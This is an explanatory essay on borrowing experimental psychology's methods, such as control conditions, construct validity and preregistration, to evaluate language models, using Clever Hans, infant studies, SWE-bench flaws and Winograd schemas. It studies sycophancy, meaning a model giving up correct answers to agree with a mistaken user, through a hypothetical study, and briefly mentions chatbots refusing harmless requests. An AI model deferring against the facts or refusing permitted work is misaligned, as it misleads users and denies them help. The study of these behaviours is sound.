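# Using the methods of experimental psychology to evaluate language models

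## Benchmarks, experiments and the case for borrowing from psychology

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Such models underlie chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude. Developers and researchers judge them mostly by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule that lets anyone compare models. Some psychologists, along with some researchers in natural language processing (the branch of computer science that deals with human language), think benchmark scores are a poor basis for claiming that a model can reason or work out what another person believes. They would rather test models the way psychologists test adults, infants and animals. Using these methods does not require anyone to believe that a machine has a mind. *Running cognitive evaluations* (2023), an early guide to such testing, sets that question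 aside and deals only with what a researcher may infer from a test result.

### Two ways of testing a model

In a benchmark study, researchers put the same questions to several models, mark the answers by the same rule and rank the models by the share they got right. A buyer or developer can use the ranking to see which model does best on these questions, but not why. A psychological experiment begins with a hypothesis, a claim that could turn out to be inconsistent with the results. The researcher changes one thing, holds the rest constant, and then looks for anything else that could have produced the difference in results.

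Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, describes a school arithmetic problem in *Jagged Intelligence* (2026), an essay in The Yale Review. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday twice as many as on Friday, though five of Sunday's are a bit small. How many kiwis does Oliver have? The answer is 190, with or without the remark about size. A benchmark study would mix this problem in with many others and report the percentage answered correctly. Researchers at Apple compared problems with and without such remarks, and in 2025 they found that every model they tested did substantially worse when the irrelevant detail was present. A single score on either version would have hidden this effect. The models they tested are now old and the result is no guide to current ones, but the design is still sound.

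In this example, each problem is an *item*, and each answer a model gives to one item under one prompt is a *run*. The versions with and without the remark are two *conditions*. The version without it is the *control condition*, because it keeps nearly everything the same except the feature under study. The remark also makes the problem longer, so length is a possible *confound*, something that varies along with the feature under study and could explain the result instead. A stricter experiment would add a condition with a remark of equal length that contains no number.

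Researchers use the items to measure a *construct*, an ability or tendency, which in this case is mathematical reasoning. They cannot observe reasoning directly, so they choose an *operationalisation*, a concrete task and score that stand in for it, and they should justify that choice to their readers.

*Measurement*, a chapter in a textbook on experimental methods, distinguishes two properties of a measure. *Reliability* is the degree to which it gives the same result when repeated. For example, five measurements of one person's height of 171, 172, 171, 173 and 172 centimetres show that the tape measure is reliable. *Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting the score as a measure of the construct. Repeating a measurement does not provide this evidence, since the height readings would be just as consistent if someone used them to measure intelligence.

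Small changes in wording can undermine a test's validity. In *Experimental Design and Analysis for AI Researchers*, a 2024 tutorial at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Hermann, Hu and Mozer compare the sum 1 + 2 with a question about how many items Marco has if he has one pedometer and two pomelos. The arithmetic is the same, but a wrong answer to the second question may come from not knowing the words. They say construct validity is central to experimental design but has received little attention in AI research. That neglect may explain some long-running disagreements. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026), a study in the journal *Nature* found that contradictory claims about whether AI can reason stem from tests that require very different levels of the same abilities.

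### Why psychology tightened its methods

Psychologists developed their present standards through difficult experience. Between 2011 and 2014, a large group of them repeated published experiments to see how many of the results would replicate. *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reported 100 replications of studies from the 2008 issues of three leading journals. Each team asked the original authors for their materials, submitted its plan for review and registered the plan publicly before running the study.

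Of the original studies, 97% had reported a statistically significant result, but only 36% of the replications did. By the usual convention, a result is significant if one at least as extreme would occur less than one time in twenty when no real effect exists. The average effect, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.40 to 0.20. Small samples do not explain why so few results replicated, because the replications had an average statistical power of 92%. If the original effects had been real and as large as reported, about 89 of the 97 originally significant results should have been significant again, but only 35 were. Half of the results in cognitive psychology replicated, compared with a quarter of those in social psychology.

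A failed replication does not prove the original finding false, since the second team may have changed something that mattered or missed a real effect by chance. The replication rate also depends on how it is measured. The replicating teams judged that 39% of the effects had replicated. When the Collaboration combined the original and new data, 68% of the effects were significant, but this assumes the original results were unbiased, which is in doubt.

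The project measured the problem but did not isolate its causes. Its report cites earlier work on selective reporting and selective analysis. Hermann and colleagues give the example of a researcher who runs ten versions of an experiment and reports the one that worked. If no effect exists and each version independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Psychologists call this *p-hacking*, which means varying the choices in a study until a result is statistically significant, then reporting only that version. It need not be dishonest. Reasonable people differ on which answers to exclude and which score to analyse, and a researcher who decides after looking at the data will tend to find good reasons for the choice that worked.

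Psychology's best-known remedy is *preregistration*, in which researchers make a time-stamped record of their hypotheses, methods and planned analyses before they see the results, often using a template. Readers can then tell which hypotheses the researchers added after seeing the results.

Benchmark research has had its own defences against selective reporting. When everyone uses the same test set and scoring rule, authors cannot quietly drop items that hurt their results or change the measure afterwards, and public scoring lets rivals check their claims. Some benchmarks also hide test items. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, consists of 1,000 puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one. Its creator, François Chollet, published 800 and kept 200 back. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines*, the written version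 of a keynote at NeurIPS 2025, Mitchell describes a 2024 contest that offered $600,000 for a program that reached a set accuracy on 100 hidden tasks, which no entry did. Announcing the pass mark in advance and hiding the items restricts entrants about as much as preregistration would.

Authors can still choose which benchmarks to report, which prompt to use and how many attempts to allow. *Machine Psychology* (Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) describes the traditional routine, in which researchers train a model on one part of a dataset and test it on another. That separation is now hard to maintain because training data come from much of the internet. Nor do researchers directly train models for the abilities people most want to know about, such as learning a new task from a few examples in the prompt. A fixed test set can help prevent inflated scores, but it may not establish what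 those scores measure.

### What the advocates propose

The psychologist Michael Frank (2023) made a brief early case for borrowing from psychology in a social-media thread in April 2023, when people were posting single screenshots of ChatGPT as proof of what language models could or could not do. He treated one answer from a model as equivalent to one measurement of one person. He pointed out that it would be very odd to ask someone in the street a question about graph colouring, a standard problem in computer science, and conclude from the reply what people in general can compute.

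Frank's minimum for a claim about a model's ability has four parts: many items and many runs, a range of prompts, evidence that the task is a valid measure of the construct, and a control condition. "Many" means at least dozens of each, since the result on a single item may reflect a quirk of that item. The prompts should vary because models are sensitive to phrasing, just as children often pass or fail a task depending on how an adult frames it. For the control condition, Frank draws on research on theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others think. In a false-belief task, someone puts an object in one place, somebody else moves it, and the subject must say where the first person will look. The usual control replaces the person with a photograph taken before the move. It still requires the subject to keep an outdated picture apart from the present facts, but it doesn't require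 reasoning about what someone believes.

Some of these demands are easier to meet than others. A laboratory can add runs and prompts by using more computing time, but establishing validity and choosing a good control require an argument specific to the construct, and the thread gives no rule for when that argument is strong enough. After replies from readers, Frank added that the items should be absent from the model's training data and that researchers should vary whatever settings they can reach, such as temperature, which controls how random the answers are. The summary of Frank's short article *Baby steps in evaluating the capacities of large language models* (2023) presents the methods of developmental psychology as a complement to standard computational approaches.

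Mitchell's keynote covers much of the same ground and adds to it. It sets out six principles, which Mitchell later published as an article in *AI Magazine* (2026):

1. Be aware of the human habit of seeing human qualities in other things.
2. Doubt every hypothesis, your own included, and design control experiments for other strategies that could produce the same behaviour.
3. Vary the test items to see whether the ability survives.
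4. Be curious about the mechanism behind the answers.
5. Distinguish performance, what a system does on a given task, from competence, the capacity it has.
6. Analyse the errors, and welcome negative results.

Mitchell thinks the second may be the most important and says that AI evaluation largely ignores it. Her example is the psychologist Oscar Pfungst, who found that Clever Hans, a horse famous for doing sums, was reading his questioners' faces. The fourth and sixth go beyond Frank's minimum, and ARC shows what they can add. Soon after the 2024 contest, OpenAI's model o3 scored 87.5% on a new set of 100 ARC tasks. Mitchell and colleagues then gave o3, two other models and a group of people a simpler version of the puzzles, and asked for the rule as well as the finished grid. When the grid was right, the stated rule was the intended one about 70% of the time for the models and about 90%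 for people. Some of the models' rules depended on the numbers that encoded the colours, which the puzzle's designers meant to be arbitrary. A stated rule is only a self-report, which Mitchell calls a first approximation to the mechanism. But the models' stated rules almost always matched the grids they produced, even when the grids were wrong, which makes it more likely that the models were using those rules.

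Mitchell also claims that a model's benchmark performance rarely predicts what it can do in the real world, which is probably too sweeping. The *Nature* study built an "ability profile" for each model to predict its performance on unfamiliar tasks, which suggests that part of the problem is reducing a test to one number. NeurIPS's abstract of the keynote, *On the Science of "Alien Intelligences"*, is worded more carefully. There, the gap between test scores and real-world tasks "may be due in part" to neglect of sound experimental protocols.

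### Machine psychology

Hagendorff and colleagues call the study of models through behavioural experiments "machine psychology". Researchers use benchmarks mainly to compare and improve models. Machine psychologists want to understand patterns of behaviour and what produces them, well enough to predict how a model will generalise and where it will fail, so a low score may interest them as much as a high one.

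Machine psychology experiments follow a set form, in which the researcher predicts behaviour Y if the model has construct X and behaviour Z if it does not. Y might have some other cause, so researchers use control conditions. Y might also be absent even though the model has X, just as a person who can add may get an easy sum wrong. Machine psychologists study inputs and outputs rather than the network's internal workings, so outsiders can study commercial models whose internals the developers keep private. However, every conclusion about what lies behind the behaviour is an inference, and its reliability depends on the controls. Hagendorff and colleagues cite the Open Science Collaboration's results as a warning, and they fault many existing studies in their own field for small samples and for reusing published test questions word for word.

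Much of the case for borrowing from psychology depends on the distinction between its methods and its tests. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, argue that researchers should stop using human intelligence and personality tests on AI systems and build tests designed for AI. Their objection doesn't apply to the experimental method, and if anything strengthens the case for it. An intelligence test relies on assumptions about the people who take it, such as that they have not absorbed a vast store of similar questions and answers. A control condition requires far fewer assumptions and can expose that kind of memorisation.

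A hypothetical study can show how to borrow psychology's method without borrowing a ready-made test. A research team has noticed that a language model answers a factual question correctly when a user simply asks it, but sometimes wrongly when the user first mentions a mistaken belief. For example, the model says Canberra when asked for the capital of Australia, but may agree with a user who says they are fairly sure it is Sydney. A benchmark of general knowledge would measure how many capitals the model gets right. The team instead wants to know whether the model gives up correct factual answers *because* the user holds a wrong opinion.

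## Defining the ability and stating a hypothesis that could fail

The team will probably first call what it has noticed sycophancy. People use that word for several kinds of behaviour, and evidence of one is not necessarily evidence of another. According to *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026), most researchers have studied sycophancy as putting agreement with the user ahead of accuracy, which they can measure only when a question has a right answer. Rehani and colleagues wanted a measure for conversations about relationships or moral dilemmas, which often have no right answer. In three studies, 877 people each read a conversation between a user and a chatbot and rated how the chatbot behaved. The ratings fell into three groups, which the researchers named uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. These were related but distinct, so a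 chatbot may gush over a question and still correct the mistake in it.

A team that counts wrong answers therefore learns about agreement on matters of fact but not about flattery. That is fine if the team limits its claims to such agreement. The claim that "the model is sycophantic" is much broader, and it is hard to refute because its defenders can always respond to a disappointing result by pointing to some other kind of sycophancy.

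### From a loose claim to a prediction

"The model can reason" has the same faults. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses the GSM8K benchmark to show how researchers can make such a claim specific enough to test. The construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The operationalisation is a set of school word problems with short answers, marked correct only if they match the key exactly. A researcher can then predict, for example, that a model's accuracy will stay about the same when someone rewrites the problems with new names and numbers. A large fall would contradict this prediction, whereas no score could contradict the claim that the model has some capacity to reason.

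A GSM8K score can misrepresent the construct it is meant to measure. GSM8K's developers attribute the difficulty of its problems to reading comprehension as well as logical reasoning, so a model might fail because it misreads a problem. It might also reach the right number through faulty reasoning, which exact matching would not catch. Researchers therefore have to argue that the score mostly reflects the construct, and psychologists have spent seventy years working out what such an argument needs.

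### Construct validity and the evidence for it

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) is the classic account. An employer who uses a block-moving test to hire workers cares only whether the scores predict something useful. A psychologist who claims that a test measures anxiety has a harder job, because no single outcome defines anxiety.

Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test, meant to measure anxiety, whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relation, and 1 a perfect one.) That correlation is enough if the aim is only to predict sweating. But the test might measure academic ambition instead, since failure would upset ambitious students too. If the scores also correlate 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale and 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness,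 but hardly at all with social class or career aims, then ambition looks like a poor explanation.

Cronbach and Meehl called the web of stated relations between a construct, other constructs and observable behaviour a *nomological network*. Researchers test the network through its predictions, and if these keep failing, they can no longer claim that the test measures the construct. They also have to spell the network out. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that a test detects repressed hostility will convince only the second. Researchers could disagree in the same way about what counts as sycophancy. Cronbach and Meehl treated validity as a matter of degree, so calling a test "valid" without qualification doesn't tell the reader how valid it is.

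For language models, four kinds of evidence are especially useful. One is *content*, which means that the test items should sample the full range of the construct. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that reuses questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators. The examiners chose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score is weak evidence that a model can calculate with larger numbers.

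Scores on a test should also agree with scores on other tests of the same construct, which psychologists call *convergent* validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) takes mathematics as its example. If the benchmarks MATH, FrontierMath, AIME 2024 and MathBench all measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others. Cronbach and Meehl pointed out that when two such tests disagree, we can't tell from the disagreement alone whether the problem is with one of the tests or with the construct.

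Agreement between measures is weak evidence that they capture the same ability, though, if better models do better at everything. Scores therefore also need *discriminant* validity, meaning that they don't correlate strongly with measures of other things. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, had people and three language models rate how far chatbots padded their answers with disclaimers, preambles and offers of further help. The language models' ratings correlated 0.87 with the number of words in the answers, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. The models were rating something very close to length, even though an answer can be long without being padded.

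Finally, scores should predict behaviour outside the test. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) describes how researchers adapted the Implicit Association Test, which measures attitudes without relying on self-report, to see whether models leaned towards positive or negative associations with 5,000 neutral words. The scores correlated above 0.85 with the sentiment of text the models generated.

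### What reviewers found in 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues checked how often benchmark authors supply evidence of this sort. They started with 46,114 papers published from 2018 to 2024 at six leading machine learning and natural language processing conferences. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model screened those down to 522. From these, 29 expert reviewers kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. A reviewer then coded each paper using a fixed list of questions about the ability it aimed to measure, the tasks, the scoring and the authors' claims. The reviewers coded a random 46 papers twice, and their agreement averaged only 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the study's percentages are approximate.

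In 78.2% of the papers the authors defined what they were measuring. The reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions contested, which leaves about 41% of all the benchmarks with a widely accepted definition. A contested definition is no great fault, since authors who state one at least show readers how to interpret the scores. Other counts are harder to excuse:

- 53.4% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity, and the reviewers counted even an author's suggestion that the design better captured what users want.
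- 35.2% compared the benchmark with others for similar abilities, and 31.2% with a more realistic setting.
- Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.
- 12.3% took all their items from datasets that happened to be easy to get.
- 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Because the review covers only conference papers, it can miss benchmarks that companies release themselves, some of them very influential.

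### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in 2024, became a standard measure of programming ability. It contains 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a project's code and a written report of a fault, and has to change the code to fix it. It succeeds if the new code passes a set of tests that the model never sees. OpenAI had three experts check every problem before release. The research group Epoch AI once estimated that 5–10% of the problems contained errors, and now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

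OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. Models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training, and many of the tests rejected correct solutions. OpenAI's engineers audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. For example, one set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the problem description. A programmer who fixed the fault but gave the function another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description never mentioned.

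The 59.4% applies only to the problems that OpenAI picked because a model kept failing them. That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the 500 in the benchmark. A model that solved every sound problem and none of those 82 would score about 84%. The flaws matter little when models score 30%, but the best score had reached 80.9%, and at that level a gain of a few points could easily reflect luck in guessing function names or memory of the originals.

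The tests also passed code that the projects' maintainers would reject. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation group METR had four maintainers from three of the projects review 296 AI-written changes without knowing who or what had written them. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that the projects had adopted. After adjusting for this inconsistency, METR found that they would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had one attempt each, with no feedback, so METR does not treat the result as a limit on what models can do. But it does show that the benchmark score was a poor estimate of how much usable code the models produced.

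METR found wrongful rejections on only 1 of the 27 issues it checked, far fewer than OpenAI did. Much of the gap probably comes from OpenAI's choice of problems, and METR's sample was small.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew that recommendation as well in July 2026, as The Stack reported in *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. After another audit, OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks were broken. Both benchmarks defined what counts as a solution using tests that programmers had written to check one particular change. Expert checking before release did not fix this problem, and even careful checking may not be able to.

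### Human personality questionnaires

The problem gets worse when researchers borrow the construct as well as the items. A personality questionnaire works in people because their answers to different items are correlated. Someone who usually makes the first move in social situations also tends to make friends quickly in a new place, and psychologists explain this by an underlying trait, extraversion. *Factor analysis* is a statistical method that groups answers that rise and fall together into factors. Without such a grouping, researchers have little reason to average ten answers and call the result extraversion.

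Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, gave two questionnaires to 365 people in Britain and to three GPT models, each of which answered them about 400 times. One questionnaire measures six general traits and the other measures dark traits such as sadistic cruelty. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items every time, which ruled out factor analysis. The other two models' answers about dark traits showed no sign of a common factor. When the researchers tried to fit the six-trait structure to these two models' answers on the general questionnaire, they got impossible values for GPT-3.5 Turbo and no solution for GPT-4.

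These are old models, and the comparison has two weaknesses. The six-trait structure fitted the human answers only moderately well. The researchers also treated repeated runs of one model as different people, which they openly state is an assumption. Runs of one model differ because of random sampling and the temperature setting, and it isn't obvious why that variation should resemble the differences between people. The result undermines the use of these trait scores for the models, but it doesn't show that models have no stable tendencies.

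*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) reports a similar mismatch, with links between items and traits that differ substantially from those in people. The technical requirement is *measurement invariance*. Sühr and colleagues write it as

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

where X is the set of answers, ξ the trait, y a level of that trait and g the group. Respondents with the same level of the trait should have the same distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to. If that fails between people and models, a model's higher score for agreeableness doesn't mean that it is more agreeable.

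Several studies that Contreras cites give human questionnaires some support, since a model gave broadly the same profile each time. The problem may also lie in the human traits rather than in questionnaires as such. Lin thinks measures designed for language models are more promising, and cites one that drew values from models' free text and largely recovered the structure that a theory of human values predicts.

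In a preregistered study, Contreras tested whether language models' descriptions of themselves match their behaviour. Twenty-five models answered a new questionnaire 30 times. Its 300 items described things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests. The answers grouped into five factors that were highly consistent by the usual statistical checks. Then 151 people rated samples of the models' actual behaviour. The average correlation between the models' self-descriptions and people's ratings was 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40, but its interval also included zero. With only 25 models, the results can't rule out a modest correlation for individual factors, but they do rule out a moderate average correlation. When Contreras measured the same tendencies with short scenarios instead of direct statements, the models' rankings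 were unrelated to their rankings on the direct statements.

So the team should test whether the model gives way to users by putting it in situations where it could and observing what it does, rather than by asking it.

### Lin's argument for two kinds of validity

Comparing behaviour under different conditions raises a second set of problems. Lin argues that psychologists developed two traditions of validity largely apart, and that research on language models needs both. The *psychometric* tradition deals with what a score means, and uses the kinds of evidence described above. The *causal inference* tradition deals with whether a researcher's manipulation changed the score, and whether the result holds elsewhere. In an experiment on a model, the same answers are both the measurement and the outcome. An experimenter with a poor measure is explaining noise, and a poor design can make an incidental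 effect of wording look like a psychological trait.

Lin is right that a causal claim about a model's tendencies needs both a valid measure and a sound experiment. In one of Lin's examples, a study of moral dilemmas, changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' apparent preferences. In another, researchers compared simulated Chinese and American subjects but wrote the prompts in Chinese for one group and English for the other, so nobody can tell whether culture or language made the difference. A perfect questionnaire would not have fixed that problem, and even a perfect experiment can't make up for a self-report scale that barely predicts behaviour.

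Lin's proposed order of work is less convincing. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) sets out six stages and holds that researchers cannot design robust experiments until they have validated their instrument, though they may return to earlier stages. Cronbach and Meehl saw no such order, and listed experiments among the ways of validating a test. In such an experiment, researchers change the thing the test is supposed to measure and see whether the scores change. This is the most direct evidence available on whether a test measures deference to the user. If a model's accuracy does not depend on whether the user believes the wrong answer, a fall in accuracy does not measure deference.

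Another of Lin's warnings applies almost word for word to the invented study. Researchers sometimes imitate social pressure with a prompt such as "Everyone agrees with X. What do you think?" Lin objects that this may only make agreeing words more probable, without engaging anything like a person's wish to belong. The objection is strong against the claim that a model feels pressure to conform, but much weaker against the claim that it answers wrongly more often when the user is mistaken. Learned associations between opinions and agreement could produce those wrong answers, and the user is misinformed either way. Lin allows for the second kind of claim, and calls for "computational analogs" that keep a construct's role in an explanation without assuming a human mechanism.

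Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that psychologists themselves rarely follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, and that nobody knows how valid many popular measures are. For studies that describe a model's behaviour, Lin's workflow requires every kind of psychometric evidence, including how the model produces its answers and what follows from using the scores. This is reasonable for a team that wants to report a model's level of anxiety, but seems excessive for one that marks factual answers against a key.

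### The hypothesis of the invented study

The team drops the word "sycophancy" and names its construct *deference to the user*, which it defines as the tendency to give up a correct factual answer because the user holds a different view. The definition has to accompany the name because one of Contreras's five factors is also called deference, but means staying within the scope of a request and withholding judgement.

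The measure is accuracy on factual questions. For good content evidence, the questions should cover many topics besides capital cities, and each should have a settled answer and a plausible wrong one. The team also needs a rule for scoring replies that are hard to classify. "Canberra, though many people think it is Sydney" counts as correct. The team decides to score "You may well be right" as incorrect, because the model has abandoned the correct answer without committing to another, and to record such replies separately.

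The team separates deference from general knowledge by comparing the model's accuracy on the same questions under different conditions. For convergent evidence, it could add a second task in which the user objects only after the model has answered correctly, and test several models to see whether those that defer in one task also defer in the other. To show that the results predict behavior in ordinary conversations, the team would have to examine conversations in which users mention a mistaken belief in passing, though none of this evidence would support a claim about flattery.

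The hypothesis is that the model will answer fewer questions correctly when the prompt presents a wrong answer as the user's own view than when the prompt mentions the same answer without attributing it to the user. Equal accuracy in these two conditions would count against the hypothesis, as would higher accuracy when the user holds the wrong answer. Suppose the model answers 95% of the questions correctly when the user simply asks them, 80% when the user believes the wrong answer, and 80% when the prompt only mentions it. The hypothesis would have failed, because accuracy fell just as far when the wrong answer wasn't attributed to the user. The team would have found that mentioning a wrong answer lowers accuracy, but not that the model defers to the user.

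## Control conditions that rule out other explanations

A model can answer correctly or incorrectly for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. *Running Cognitive Evaluations on Large Language Models* (Ivanova, 2023) gives a two-step procedure. The researcher first lists other ways the model could have reached its answers, then designs control conditions in which those ways would lead to different results. For example, a model that correctly picks one of two words may simply favour the word that is more common in ordinary text. To check, the researcher can delete the question and offer the same two words again. If the model still picks the same word, its correct answer is weak evidence that it understood the question.

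Listing the possible alternative explanations for a result is usually harder than designing control conditions to test them. No method guarantees a complete list, and a control condition rules out only explanations that somebody has thought of.

### Clever Hans

By 1904 Clever Hans, the German horse in Mitchell's example, was famous for doing sums, reading words and identifying musical notes, giving his answers by tapping a hoof. Observers who suspected a trick tested him without his owner, Wilhelm von Osten. Hans still answered correctly, and an official inquiry that year declared his abilities genuine, as Mitchell recounts in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. Removing von Osten was a good control for secret signals from him, but it left open the possibility that anyone who asked Hans a question was signalling without meaning to.

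In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst describes testing this by making sure that nobody present knew the answer. Hans tapped the right number in 8% of 49 tests when Pfungst held up number cards that no person could see, and in 98% of 42 tests when the questioner knew the number. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans had heard both. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right. The experimenters repeated each test immediately, this time knowing the sum, and Hans got 29 of 31 right. Because the two kinds of test alternated, the difficulty of the sums and the horse's fatigue can't explain the gap.

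Pfungst then fitted Hans with large blinders to find out which sense the horse was using. Hans strained to see round them and often succeeded. He was right in 89% of the 56 tests in which he saw the questioner, and in 6% of the 35 in which he certainly did not. He wore the blinders in both cases, so discomfort can't have caused the failures. Pfungst classed another 11 tests as "undecided", and an earlier series with smaller blinders shows why he needed this category. In that series, Hans was right in 24% of 25 unseen tests and 72% of 39 undecided ones. Von Osten had counted the undecided tests as unseen, which would have raised the score for unseen tests to about 53%.

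The cue was a small movement of the questioner's head, rather than the facial expression that Mitchell and others describe. Questioners leaned forward slightly after asking a question, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they jerked their heads up a little, and he stopped.

Even Pfungst's tests had gaps. Hans correctly gave the weekday for 4 of 14 dates that the questioner had not worked out, but his keeper was standing nearby and knew those four answers. Pfungst also gave little weight to correct answers of three, because Hans tended to tap three times whatever the question. Von Osten believed that Hans could hear a question spoken silently in the mind. In von Osten's tests, Hans failed 95% of the time when the supposed sound was blocked, and never failed when it wasn't. Pfungst repeated these tests and got correct answers even with the sound blocked. He attributed von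 Osten's results to autosuggestion. Because an experimenter who expects a certain result may help to produce it, researchers try to keep whoever runs or scores a test *blind*, meaning unaware of which condition is being tested.

### Infants and helpful puppets

Pfungst's controls settled the matter, but many disputes take longer to settle. Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom reported in *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007) that infants of 6 and 10 months prefer a character who helps to one who hinders. The infants watched a wooden circle with plastic eyes try and fail to climb a hill. In some scenes a second shape pushed it to the top, and in others a third shape pushed it down. When an experimenter offered the infants the helper and the hinderer, most reached for the helper.

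To test the simpler explanation that infants like to see things go up, the researchers replaced the climber with an eyeless block that never moved by itself. Infants then chose the two pushers equally often. But the researchers had missed another difference between the scenes, which was that the climber bounced up and down when it reached the top of the hill but not when it ended up at the bottom.

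Scarf, Imuta and colleagues (2012), in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, moved the bounce. They showed puppet scenes to 48 ten-month-olds in three groups of 16:

| When the climber bounced | Infants choosing the helper |
|---|---|
| At the top, after help | 12 of 16 |
| At the bottom, after hindrance | 4 of 16 |
| In both scenes | 8 of 16 |

The infants' choices depended on the bounce, whereas infants who were judging the characters' conduct should have preferred the helper every time. Parents closed their eyes during the choice and the experimenter did not know which shape had helped, so neither could prompt the infant as Hans's questioners had prompted him. The groups were small, though. Scarf and colleagues used a one-sided test, which counts only results in the predicted direction, and got a probability of 0.038 for a split of 12 to 4. A two-sided test gives about 0.077, which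 is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, replied that the new puppets had introduced a confound. In the original scenes the climber's pupils were fixed so that it looked uphill. Scarf's climber had loose pupils that rolled downwards, so infants may not have realised that it wanted to reach the top. Hamlin made new videos to test the two explanations. When the climber looked uphill but never bounced, 19 of 25 infants chose the helper. When it bounced but its pupils were loose, only 12 of 25 did. Bouncing was therefore neither necessary for the preference nor enough to produce it. A sceptic could answer that infants might respond to the direction of a puppet's eyes, which is also a visual feature, without judging anyone.

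Then 37 laboratories repeated the original experiment together and published the results as *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2024). According to Mitchell, they found no significant difference between how often infants chose the helper and the hinderer. Even experiments with good control conditions need enough data. If the preference in the hill scene is absent or very small, the argument over bouncing and gaze may have been about chance differences between groups of 16 to 25 infants.

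The wider question is still open. In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026) used a scene in which one puppet returns a lost ball and another takes it away, and measured where infants looked rather than what they reached for. In their preregistered experiment, infants looked more at consistent helpers than at consistent hinderers. They also cite meta-analyses, which pool many studies, as showing a robust preference for helpers even when the failed replications are included. Mitchell tells the story as an example of researchers repeatedly testing one another's explanations.

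### Minimal pairs and stripped sentences

Language model researchers have had some disputes of this kind. The three best-known cases involve models from 2018 to 2023. Today's models far surpass them, so the scores are outdated, but the experimental designs are still useful.

*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) traces the first case to a test that Hector Levesque proposed in 2011. Each problem is a *minimal pair*, two items identical except for the feature that ought to change the answer. One item is "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too small", and the other replaces "small" with "large". The model has to say what "it" refers to, which is the suitcase in the first item and the trophy in the second. The grammar gives no clue, so the test seems to require knowledge of how objects fit into one another.

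In 2018, the first system to beat chance got 57.1% of the original 285 problems right, according to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023). A year later, a version of the model RoBERTa with extra training reached 90.1%. Few people took this improvement as evidence that machines had acquired common sense, and researchers began looking for shortcuts that could explain it.

Levesque and colleagues warned that a model could solve some Winograd schema problems, which ask what a pronoun refers to, without understanding the whole sentence. In "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", "they" must mean the women because pills can't be pregnant, so the rest of the sentence is unnecessary. In another example, a racecar zoomed past a school bus because "it" was going so fast, and a model can find the answer just by associating racecars with speed. Ivanova recounts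 that, despite these warnings, later researchers found that simple associations could solve more than 10% of the original problems.

One control that Elazar and colleagues added was to count a pair as correct only if the model got both sentences right. A model that gives the same answer to both sentences, such as always choosing the trophy, gets half the sentences right but none of the pairs. Random guessing gets a quarter of the pairs. A model that gets 90% of sentences right could get anywhere from 80% to 90% of pairs, depending on how often two errors fall in the same pair.

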